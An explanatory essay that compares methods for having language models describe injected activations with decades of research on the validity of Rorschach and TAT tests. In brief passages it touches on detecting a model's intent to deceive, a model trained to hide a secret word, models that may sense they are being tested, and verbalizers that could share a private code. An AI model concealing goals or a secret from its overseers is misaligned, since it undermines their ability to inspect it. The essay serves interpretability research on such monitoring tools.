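# Judging a language model's descriptions of injected activations by the validity standards of projective tests

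## How language models are made to describe injected activations

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate lists, called activations, contain what the model has computed about its input so far, but a person cannot read them. Since 2024, several research groups have therefore copied activations into a language model and had that model describe them in ordinary words. The description may reflect what the activation contains, or it may be what the model would have written without it. Psychologists faced a similar problem with projective tests such as the Rorschach, in which a person describes an inkblot and an examiner treats the description as evidence about the person.

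In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, computed a list of numbers that represented the word "dust" inside the company's model Claude Opus 4.1. He added this list to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The prompt didn't mention dust, but the model replied that it had "a distinct sense of 'dust' that feels artificially prominent in my processing". When Lindsey injected nothing, the model replied that it detected nothing.

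The injection evidently caused the model to say "dust". But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study of openly available models, points out that it is no surprise if a model outputs "bread" after someone adds a "bread" direction late in its computation. The rest of the reply, about dryness, fine granular matter and a salience that did not fit the conversation, is even weaker evidence. Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishment, because his experiment can verify only that the model reported an injection and named the right concept. How strong the evidence from "dust" is depends on how the word got into the reply, which differs from method to method.

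### Layers, activations and injection

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Gemma3-27B, one of the open models in the follow-up study, has 62). At each token position a layer does two things. Its attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network, the MLP, transforms the result. Each component adds its output to the vector already there:

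a = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = a + MLP(a)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ at one token position. Because each layer adds to what came before, the running total is called the "residual stream". After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

Injection alters one of these vectors, h, at an intermediate layer. A researcher can replace h with another vector v, or add v at some strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. The model then runs as usual, with the layers above the injection and later token positions using the altered vector. The layers below are unaffected.

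The target model is the model whose activation somebody wants to understand, and the verbalizer is the model that describes that activation in words. Sometimes they are the same model.

### Verbalizers without special training

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized the untrained approach in *Patchscopes*. The researcher runs the target model on a source text and saves one activation, for example the one over the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". She then writes a separate inspection prompt containing a placeholder such as "x" or "?". While the verbalizer processes this prompt, she replaces the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer with the saved one and lets the verbalizer continue the text. The wording of the inspection prompt determines what kind of information she is trying to elicit. For example, "The largest city in x" is meant to elicit a fact about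 a country, while a string of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?") is meant to make the verbalizer repeat whatever the placeholder now stands for.

The verbalizer can be the target model itself, in which case the activation is injected unchanged, or it can be a different model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna describe activations from the 7-billion-parameter version, after fitting a mapping from the smaller model's vectors to the larger model's. In this method, the verbalizer has only its ordinary training to predict text, so it has not been rewarded for its descriptions of activations.

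For the Diana example, the inspection prompt listed three subjects with short descriptions and then the placeholder, and the researchers repeated the injection with activations from successive layers. Activations from the first two layers gave "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 4 gave a title that female sovereigns hold, layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 Diana herself, with her dates and a remark about her beauty and humanitarian work. Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret the sequence as the model gradually identifying whom the phrase refers to. That is a fair reading of the identity, but a verbalizer that has reached "Diana, Princess of Wales" can supply the dates from memory. The verbalizer's contribution is easier to see in their other example, where the descriptions for the last word of "Alexander the Great" gave Great Britain and the Great Depression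 before Alexander. An early activation that held little more than the word "Great" would produce the same sequence, with the verbalizer completing a familiar phrase each time.

The researchers acknowledge that computation after the injection can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the activation stored all the information in it. The procedure does ensure that the activation is the only thing from the source text that reaches the verbalizer. A smaller problem is that when the injection happens at a later layer, subsequent tokens can still draw on the original placeholder in the layers below. The researchers suspect that this spoils some of the longer descriptions.

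Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed SelfIE at the same time. It works much the same way but prompts the model for a summary. Their main experiments used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as both the target model and the verbalizer. The user's message consists of five placeholder tokens, and the reply begins with the prewritten words "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, the researchers replace the activations at all five placeholders with the saved activation, and they repeat this each time the model generates a token.

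Chen and colleagues noticed that the model tended to keep talking. If a description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may hold the whole statement, or it may hold only "Mount Everest" and the rest may follow because that is how sentences about Mount Everest go. They scored each token t for relevance:

relevance(t) = P(t | prompt, earlier tokens, activation injected) − P(t | prompt, earlier tokens)

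In an invented example, "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the injection and 0.01 without it, so it scores 0.89. The word "tourist", coming after "Mount Everest is a popular", has a probability of 0.35 with the injection and 0.33 without it, so it scores 0.02, and the reader should attribute it to the preceding words. The score is conservative, because a word that the activation does carry will also score low if the preceding words already make it likely.

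Both methods insert a vector where the verbalizer has never received one of that kind. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main weakness of Patchscopes, because the foreign vector can push the verbalizer's own activations outside their normal range, and important parts of the original may be distorted or lost.

Lindsey's concept injection also uses a model with no special training for the task, but the researcher decides in advance what the vector will mean. To make the vector for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust.", recorded the activation on the token just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words. This leaves roughly what is particular to dust. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations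 and asked whether it detected one. He added the vector about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, from just before the question until the end of the reply, with a strength of 2 in the dust example. A second language model graded a reply as a success if it was coherent, affirmed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about a fifth of trials at the best settings.

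The rule about order comes from Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which has four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The influence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by rereading its own output does not qualify. Finally, the description must rest on some internal registration of the state, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation. To explain this last condition, he gives the example of a model that is stimulated to say "love" while being asked what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate and grounded, but nothing in the model registered the state before it produced the word. This is less likely to happen with a yes-or-no question about unexpected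 thoughts, because an urge to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and does not claim to have demonstrated one.

### Trained verbalizers

Training on many activations is an obvious remedy for a verbalizer that has never seen one. In *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first circulated in 2024), the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and learns to answer questions about activations. The researchers put an instruction before an ordinary prompt: "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The target model answers in character, and the researchers save its activations. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The verbalizer then receives the saved activations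 followed by the question, and training raises the probability it gives to the written answer. The full set has 16,732 items covering personas, goals and facts that the prompt supplied. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the target model, the best results came from taking activations at layer 15 and putting them in at layer 0, which gives the verbalizer the most layers to process them.

Two of the design choices address problems with such training. Activations recorded over the instruction carry its words, and a verbalizer can learn to copy them. So Pan and colleagues sometimes withheld those activations and supplied only the ones over "What color is the sky?", which retain some information about the pirate instruction through attention. They also strengthened the instruction's wording because the target model did not always follow it. The training answers describe the instruction, so when the target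 model ignores it, training rewards the verbalizer for describing a pirate persona that the model did not adopt.

Activation oracles extend the recipe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), from the LatentQA data;
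- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive;
- prediction of the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the ones whose activations the oracle received.

In every case, training rewards the known correct answer. The third task needs no human or machine labels, so it can use any text. It also directly rewards an oracle for recovering text from activations, so an oracle's later ability to identify a passage's topic may partly reflect this training.

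An oracle's prompt gives the number of the source layer, a row of placeholder tokens, and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" For training the researchers took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model. They inject them after the oracle's second layer, by addition:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the activation it is added to. If the placeholder's activation has length 10 and the injected one has length 200, the injected one is scaled down to 10. This norm-matching lets one oracle handle vectors from different layers and sources without retuning, but strong and weak activations in the same direction become identical inputs to the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition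 over replacement because replacement made activations grow excessively during training.

In its summary of the work, Anthropic raises a concern that applies to any trained verbalizer. Suppose the target model has registered several details about a user but has not concluded from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target model's belief. In the worst case, Anthropic adds, oracles might offer plausible guesses.

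LatentQA and activation oracles both need someone to know the right answer during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without one by training two models together. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a special token in it, and the researchers put the activation, rescaled by a constant, in place of that token's starting vector. The prompt asks for no particular fact, only for the contents of the activation, and the verbalizer writes a description z. A second model, the reconstructor, then receives z and nothing else. It consists of the lower layers of a copy of the target model, up to the layer the activation came from, plus a learned mapping that turns its final activation into a guess ĥ at the original. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared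 distance between the original and the guess:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both models first train on summaries of the source texts, since without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor reconstructs the activation more accurately.

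A raw loss means little without a point of comparison, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always output the mean, regardless of the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. To use invented figures again, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from the mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The real systems scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summary stage and 0.6 to 0.8 with the full training.

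FVE measures how well one model recovers a vector from another model's text, averaged over a large collection of activations, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of the sentences in a description are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, so the two models could in principle use a private code. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions still contain confabulations, which are specific and confident claims that the activation does not support. For a source text about Korean historical records, one description named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned.

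### Which methods are self-description

Strictly speaking, a model describes itself only when the computation being described also produces the description. Only concept injection meets that standard, and the state being described is one that a researcher has inserted. Patchscopes and SelfIE come close when they use a single model, because the same weights produce the activation and the description, though in separate runs. When a larger Vicuna model describes a smaller one, the weights also differ, so the description is not a self-description even in this looser sense.

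LatentQA, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders use a second model, the verbalizer, to describe the target model's activations. The verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target, but training then changes only the copy, so the target is not strictly explaining itself. The two models can differ even more when the verbalizer is used. Karvonen and colleagues train an oracle on one model's activations and then apply it to versions of that model that have been trained further. The oracle may lack something the newer version has learned, and its own training gave it ways of answering that the newer version does not have.

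### Four sources of a correct-looking description

Suppose a target model processes a sentence about a traveller in the United States. A researcher injects one of the resulting activations into a verbalizer, asks which currency is involved, and gets the answer "dollar". The answer is correct, but it could have come from any of four sources.

The target model may have retrieved "dollar" by that point, and the verbalizer may have read it from the state. If so, the description may convey what *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls privileged information, which is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

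A verbalizer's answer may come from the input text. If the input sentence said that the traveller paid in dollars, and the activation preserves enough of the wording, the verbalizer can reconstruct the sentence and answer from that. This is text inversion, and the researcher learns nothing from it beyond what she could have read in the sentence. Barez and colleagues describe such shortcuts as severe and prevalent in existing verbalizers.

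The answer may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. The activation may yield only "United States", and the verbalizer may then supply the currency from what it learned in training. The answer would be the same even if the target model knew nothing about currencies. Li and colleagues found that this knowledge and the input text could together account for much of the apparent success on questions of this type, since a model that received only the text did about as well as the verbalizers.

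Finally, the verbalizer has a generic prior, which is what it tends to say because of its training, its prompt and the question, regardless of the injected activation. A question about currency may well get the answer "dollar" more often than "zloty" even if the activation has no influence. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a tendency of this sort in concept injection. Models that detected an injection but could not identify it guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

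By this standard, "dust" is a better answer than "apple" would have been, even if Lindsey had injected "apple", because a model that is guessing is less likely to say "dust". The verbalizer's own knowledge also adds little to a one-word answer. It is harder to tell whether the answer reflects the model's state or the input text. Lindsey made the vector from the model's response to a request containing the word "dust", so a model that names the concept correctly may only be recovering that word.

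## What decades of research on projective tests found, and how far it carries over

Since the 1950s, psychologists have argued about how much an examiner can learn from a person's free description of ambiguous material. In *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000) reviewed the evidence on three projective tests and reached largely negative conclusions. They say such tests use vaguer material than questionnaires and allow freer answers, but differ from them only in degree. Even a questionnaire item such as "I often have headaches" leaves people to decide what "often" means.

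### Inkblots, stories and drawings

The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published his inkblot test in 1921. It has ten symmetrical blots, five in black and white and five with colour. The examiner hands them over one at a time and asks "What might this be?", the wording given in Meyer and Viglione's *An Introduction to Rorschach Assessment*. The session lasts about 45 minutes, and scoring and interpretation take up to two hours more. An examiner can score the answers for over 100 characteristics, including what the person saw, whether it took up all or part of the blot, and whether colour, shading or apparent movement prompted it.

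Henry Murray and his student Christiana Morgan developed the Thematic Apperception Test, or TAT, in the 1930s. Most of its 31 cards show an ambiguous social scene, such as a young woman gripping the shoulders of a young man who seems to be pulling away, and one card is blank. The respondent tells a story about each card, including what led up to the scene, what is happening, what will happen next, and what the characters think and feel. Murray assumed that people usually identify with the main character. Few clinicians score the stories by fixed rules. In a survey of nearly 100 psychologists working in juvenile and family courts, 3 per cent used a standardized scoring system.

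In a figure drawing test, the examiner asks someone, often a child, to draw a person. Machover, whose 1949 work set the pattern for interpreting such drawings, linked single features to traits: large eyes to suspiciousness, heavy shading to aggressive impulses, many erasures to anxiety. Other psychologists add up many features to get one score.

Most of these tests rest on the projective hypothesis, which holds that people draw on their personalities to make sense of an unstructured stimulus, so an examiner can infer personality from their answers. Freud originally used "projection" more narrowly, to mean a defence in which people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits and impulses to others. Laboratory studies gave that idea little support, but Lilienfeld and colleagues regard the looser version, in which needs and experiences influence how people interpret ambiguous things, as relatively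 uncontroversial.

Proponents went further and argued that the tests get past conscious defences and give the examiner privileged access to conflicts and impulses that respondents don't know they have. This doesn't follow from the looser hypothesis. Personality may well influence an answer in ways an examiner can't detect, because many other things influence the answer too. In one study that the reviewers cite, women more often drew men with moustaches when the examiner had one.

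Some of the Rorschach's leading advocates did not rely on the projective hypothesis. According to Hunsley and Bailey's *Whither the Rorschach?* (2001), the psychologist John Exner held that some answers reveal how a person conceptualizes the world, while the blot largely determines others. *Can static Rorschach stimuli perceived as in motion affect corticospinal excitability?* (2023) sets out a more recent rationale that treats the test as a small sample of behaviour, so someone who is oppositional during the task is likely to be oppositional elsewhere.

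### The dispute up to 2000

Critics in the 1950s and 1960s complained that the Rorschach had no standard procedure, no adequate norms and little evidence of reliability or validity. Arthur Jensen suggested in 1965 measuring progress in clinical psychology by "the speed and thoroughness with which it gets over the Rorschach". Defenders answered that clinical experience had confirmed the test's value, as Wood, Nezworski and colleagues (2001) recount in *The Misperception of Psychopathology*.

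Exner's Comprehensive System, first published in 1974, gave detailed rules for administering and scoring the Rorschach, along with norms for children and adults, and reported favourable results from hundreds of studies. Viglione and Meyer, who defend the test, say the system dominated teaching and practice by the 1980s and 1990s. In *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal (1996) argued that nobody had adequately shown that scorers agree on most of its scores, and that some important scores were of doubtful validity. The norms later turned out to make many healthy people look disturbed. Most of the supporting studies were unpublished work from Exner's own organization, and critics who asked for the manuscripts learned that they did not exist in a form he could release.

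For their review, Lilienfeld and colleagues adapted three criteria that Wood and his co-authors had outlined for the Rorschach in a second article of 1996. They counted a score as empirically supported if:

1. it had a consistent relation to a specific symptom, disorder, trait measure or real-world behaviour;
2. several methodologically rigorous studies had found that relation;
3. independent researchers or groups had carried out the studies.

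The third criterion exists because a laboratory with a flawed way of giving or scoring a test can replicate its own error indefinitely. In one of the review's examples, an art therapist named Drachnik looked back over 15 years of children's drawings and found a protruding tongue in those of 14 of 43 sexually abused children (about 33 per cent), but in only 2 drawings from 194 other clients (about 1 per cent). Drachnik wondered whether the children were unconsciously communicating the abuse. But when two other investigators compared abused children with other children at mental health clinics, they found almost no difference.

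Researchers usually express such comparisons as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Drachnik found a d of 1.44, and the other two investigators found 0.09 and 0.08.

The Rorschach does better than this example suggests when all its scores are averaged. Meta-analyses of published studies had put its mean validity at a correlation of r = 0.30, give or take 0.05. Squaring that gives 0.09, so a typical score accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in whatever the researchers compared it with. This is a real relation, but a weak basis for a decision about one person. For example, if half of a group has a condition and half of the group scores high, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65 of every 100 high scorers have the condition, and so do 35 of every 100 low scorers.

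Even that figure may be too high, because it came from published studies only. Lilienfeld and colleagues gathered published and unpublished results on whether projective tests can detect child sexual abuse. The average effect size (d) was 0.51 across 19 published results and 0.24 across 43 unpublished ones. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen abused child would score as more abnormal than a randomly chosen non-abused child 64 per cent of the time at the published figure and 57 per cent at the unpublished one, where chance is 50. The reviewers present their estimate as preliminary, and results from one area can't establish the same bias everywhere, but they do give reason to discount an average based only on published studies.

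An average also conceals which scores do the work. The scores that met all three criteria, provisionally, were these:

| Score | Test | Supported use |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Disorder Index | Rorschach | Assessing disordered thinking |
| Prognostic Rating Scale | Rorschach | Predicting the outcome of treatment |
| Oral Dependency Scale | Rorschach | Assessing dependent behaviour |
| Deviant wording and poor fit to the blot | Rorschach | Assessing schizophrenia and borderline personality disorder |
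| Need for achievement | TAT | Predicting achievement |
| Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale | TAT | Identifying borderline personality disorder; one subscale, a history of sexual abuse |
| Overall quality of the drawing | Figure drawing | Telling disturbed from healthy people in general |

The great majority of Rorschach scores failed to meet the validity standards, as did most ways of scoring the TAT and all individual signs in figure drawings. The reviewers did not consider even the successful scores ready for routine use, partly because few had been shown to add anything to what an interview or a questionnaire provides.

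They did not conclude that the projective method itself was at fault. Their best example of a sound projective test was the Washington University Sentence Completion Test, in which people finish 36 sentences such as "If my mother ...". Jane Loevinger developed it by repeatedly drafting scoring rules, revising them against existing answers and trying them on new people. Its scores agree with interviews about a person's maturity and improve on predictions made from intelligence tests alone, but practitioners rarely use it.

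### What the defenders established

In 2005 the Society for Personality Assessment, in *The Status of the Rorschach in Clinical and Forensic Practice*, replied that the Rorschach was about as reliable and valid as other accepted personality tests. Its main evidence was a comparison of the Rorschach with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a standard questionnaire. A panel under Robert Rosenthal, a statistician with no stake in either test, found mean correlations of 0.29 for the Rorschach and 0.30 for the MMPI. The Society also cited Hibbard (2003), who argued that errors and omissions in the 2000 review had made the evidence for the Rorschach and the TAT look weaker than it was.

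The Society's comparison gives little reason to single out the Rorschach for a low average. But Hunsley and Bailey object that the panel's averages gave small studies as much weight as large ones, and that a sample of about 30 studies was too small to represent the literature on either test. When studies were weighted by size, the Rorschach's correlation with psychiatric diagnoses was 0.18.

In *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, Woike and McAdams objected that the reviewers had focused on misuse of the TAT and given too little attention to decades of successful research on motives. For example, people whose stories score high for achievement tend to delay gratification and do well in business. The reviewers replied that they had already listed the achievement score as supported, and that its average correlations with real achievement were only 0.19 and 0.22.

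Those figures come from Spangler's meta-analysis of 105 studies, which gives the claim of hidden access some of its best support. Questionnaires about achievement motivation had correlations of 0.13 and 0.15, slightly lower than the stories, and the two kinds of measure barely correlated with each other (0.09). So the stories seem to carry information about achievement that people don't give when asked directly. It is less clear that this information concerns motivation, because intelligent people also tend to score higher on the TAT measure and to earn more, and few of the studies had taken intelligence into account.

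A weak correlation with self-report is not by itself evidence of access, since a worthless test would have one too. Lilienfeld and colleagues found that some advocates of the TAT said a score for unconscious motives should not agree with questionnaires, while others offered agreement with questionnaires as proof of validity. Clinicians could likewise take violent stories as a sign of an aggressive nature whether the person telling them was aggressive or meek, since they could infer that fear held a meek person's aggression in check.

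The most thorough examination of the Rorschach came from its supporters. In *The validity of individual Rorschach variables*, Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013) reviewed the published evidence for each of the 65 main variables in Exner's system. On average, the variables correlated 0.27 with external criteria, such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, and 0.08 with what people said about themselves. The reviewers rated the support as excellent for 13 variables, good for 17 and modest for 10. They found little or no support for another 13 and no relevant studies for the remaining 12. The best-supported variables mostly concerned perception and thinking. Mihura and colleagues described their findings as less positive than those in the system's manual.

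The critics largely accepted this. In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), Wood, Garb and colleagues agreed that the evidence was compelling for four categories of cognitive scores, which they related to cognitive impairment and thought disorder, and endorsed those scores for some applied uses. In *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses* (2015), Mihura, Meyer and colleagues note that the critics also withdrew their call for a moratorium on the test. The two sides still disagreed about publication bias. The critics added unpublished dissertations to the analyses of four variables and got lower correlations. Mihura and colleagues replied that many of the dissertations were poor and that the critics had made data errors, left out studies and not reported how well their own coders agreed.

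Some supporters of the Rorschach found the 2013 results harder to accept than its critics did. *On Conducting Construct Validity Meta-Analyses for the Rorschach*, by Mihura, Meyer and colleagues, replies to a 2016 commentary that endorsed their favourable findings but rejected the same method where it had left 13 variables unsupported.

Since 2011 the Rorschach has had a new scoring system, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS). Mihura and Meyer, who helped develop it, say in *Introduction to R-PAS* (2018) that it improves on Exner's system by addressing the major criticisms. More recently, *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?* cites the reviews since 2000 as refuting the claim that the Rorschach "is invalid". This is a fair reply to a blanket dismissal, but it doesn't support the validity of the 25 variables for which the 2013 review found little evidence, none, or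 none that was relevant.

### Validity belongs to a score and a use

The argument over the Rorschach became more tractable once both sides judged the validity of its scores separately. Exner's system included a Depression Index and a Schizophrenia Index, both scored from the same session with the same ten blots and the same examiner. Lilienfeld and colleagues found that independent studies usually failed to connect the Depression Index with diagnoses of depression, while the Schizophrenia Index did distinguish psychotic patients from others. The Society for Personality Assessment, which was defending the test, reported the same difference. A psychologist who knew only that "the Rorschach has a validity of 0.30" would trust the Depression Index too much and the Schizophrenia Index too little. Garb, Wood and colleagues advise clinicians in *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical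 Practice* to learn the validity of individual scores.

The closest thing a verbalizer has to an individual score on a projective test is one kind of question about activations from one layer of one target model. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on a model they had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Success on that test is evidence that an oracle can recover that kind of word from that kind of model. Using an oracle to find out whether a model intends to deceive a user would require separate evidence, because that is a different kind of question.

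The first two criteria apply to descriptions of injected activations without much change, and the third matters as much as it did for the tongue in children's drawings. Li and colleagues tested methods that other groups had developed, and their comparison with a text-only model cast doubt on much of the verbalizers' apparent success. A striking transcript can't replace this kind of check. Lindsey's "dust" reply came from a procedure that failed on most trials, which a reader who saw only that reply couldn't know.

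### The verbalizer as respondent and as examiner

Researchers have already given projective tests to AI models. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes showing TAT pictures to models that accept images, to assess their "personality". The model is the respondent, and the examiner wants to learn about it, as in the original test. The analogy between projective tests and descriptions of injected activations is looser, and one important part of it is reversed.

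An answer y depends on both the material s and the interpreter p:

y = f(s, p)

With the Rorschach, the psychologist knows s, since everyone sees the same ten blots, and wants to learn about p. With an injected activation, the researcher wants to learn about s, and p is the verbalizer. The interpreter's own contribution, which is the signal in a projective test, is therefore noise here. This makes the least controversial part of the projective hypothesis, that interpreters fill in ambiguous material from their own experience, a reason for caution. If it holds, a verbalizer will fill in the most when it can get the least information from the activation. The answers a researcher hopes to get from a verbalizer correspond to those that Exner attributed to the blot itself, which reveal little about a person.

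Lilienfeld and colleagues recommend test material that "pulls" for the trait in question, such as a picture of a schoolboy at his desk for achievement. Questions that do this are risky with a verbalizer, which will probably name some currency if asked for one. Lilienfeld and colleagues also recommend combining many answers, because errors peculiar to single items then tend to cancel. Combining repeated readings by one verbalizer would cancel random errors in the same way, but it would not remove the influence of the verbalizer's generic prior, which every reading shares.

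The analogy is closer if the verbalizer takes the place of the examiner. A clinician looking at a patient's drawing wants to learn about the patient, and the clinician's own assumptions are noise, just as the verbalizer's are. Chapman and Chapman found in 1967 that clinicians often believe in signs in figure drawings that have no validity, and that these tend to be signs with an obvious verbal association, such as large eyes and paranoia. Clinical experience was therefore a weak defence of the tests, because a clinician who expects the association will seem to see it confirmed.

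Another study, by Cressen, asked psychologists to judge from drawings which people had schizophrenia. They did no better than chance, and they tended to choose badly drawn pictures even when healthy people had drawn them. Their judgements depended on how well the pictures were drawn, which had little to do with the illness. A verbalizer's description may similarly change with every activation, and so pass Lindsey's test of being grounded, while tracking only the wording of the input and not the belief or intention the researcher asked about.

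### What researchers can do that psychologists could not

Psychologists never had a certain answer to check a projective test against. Diagnoses, observers' ratings and questionnaires are all fallible, and Lilienfeld and colleagues remark that almost nothing in personality assessment is a criterion in the strict sense. When a score disagreed with a diagnosis, either could be wrong. A researcher who injects a vector knows exactly which vector she injected and how she made it. She still has to argue that adding the "dust" vector puts the model in the state of thinking about dust, but she can rule out many errors that psychologists could not.

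Controls are also much easier with a verbalizer, because it keeps no memory between runs. A researcher can present the same activation a thousand times, or swap in a random vector and change nothing else. People remember a test, and some TAT researchers blamed its poor repeatability on respondents who felt obliged to invent a new story the second time.

Researchers can retrain the model that describes the activations, whereas psychologists had little success training people to interpret projective tests. Levenberg asked people to tell normal from disturbed children by their drawings, a task on which guessing would get 50 per cent right. Practitioners with doctorates got 72 per cent right, interns and hospital secretaries both got 61, and an expert who had written two books on the test got 47. Critics of Exner's Rorschach system could not obtain the studies behind it, but Fraser-Taliente and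 colleagues have released the code for their natural language autoencoders, so another group can train its own verbalizer and check which claims still hold.

Retraining does not guarantee a better verbalizer. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report on a verbalizer trained on a similar principle, found that the outputs were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding context. A retrained verbalizer is also a new instrument, so the evidence for the old one may not apply to it. Hunsley and Bailey describe the same problem in court, where a psychologist might cite research on Exner's system to support conclusions from a Rorschach not scored by Exner's rules.

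## Decide what the description is evidence of, and test it on states that are known

A psychologist who validates a test score has to say what the score measures, and anyone who relies on a verbalizer's description has to make the same decision. The wording of the description rarely settles it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B a quiz of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside one option in each. The square marked the correct option 30 times and then, on the last question, a wrong one. Suppose the model chooses the marked option, and a verbalizer describes the activation at the last square as "the square marks the right answer". A reader could take this as support for any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

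1. In the input, squares had marked right answers.
2. The activation encodes the idea that squares mark right answers.
3. The model used that idea to choose its answer.
4. The model noticed that it was relying on the squares.

### Why evidence for one claim does not carry to the next

Anyone can check the claim about the input by reading the quiz. But a correct description of the quiz does not show that the activation encodes the rule, because the verbalizer could recover some of the earlier questions from the activation and infer the rule from them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which each claim in a description must be both true of the activation and grounded in it, so a lucky guess fails. The paper treats whether a description captures the computation that follows as a separate question, since a model can encode something and never use it.

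To find out whether the model had used the squares, Bazzani and Mossing removed the misleading hint and asked the last question again. They counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked option with the hint and answered correctly without it, and as uninfluenced if it gave the same wrong answer both times. They collected 438 questions of each kind, matched for difficulty, and had another language model read the description at the last square and judge which kind each question was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar quiz, but they tested whether descriptions correctly reported that the squares marked right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text.

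Scores on the influence test rose early in the autoencoder's training and then levelled off. When Bazzani and Mossing supplied activations from more layers and rewarded the verbalizer for true statements about the text, its statements about the text became more accurate, but its influence scores did not improve. A verbalizer can therefore get better at describing a text without getting better at explaining an answer. One possible reason the scores did not improve, they suggest, is that activations carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

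Researchers usually test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from earlier work at Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 activated an internal feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A description that only mentioned Texas would not have shown that the answer depended on the Texas feature.

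A separate verbalizer can name the squares even if the target model never noticed that it relied on them. To support the claim that the model noticed, the activation would have to contain information about the model's own state as well as about the squares, and the verbalizer would have to report that information. Concept injection comes closer to testing whether the model noticed, because the target model itself answers, although it can notice an injection without being able to name the injected concept.

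A missing description also proves little. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat the lack of an incriminating description as exoneration.

### Construct validity

Researchers can check the answer in the quiz case by removing the hint, but they can't check in that way whether a model believes it is being tested. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and hostility, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what counts as evidence in such cases. The idea of construct validity came from a subcommittee considering how professional standards for tests would apply to projective techniques.

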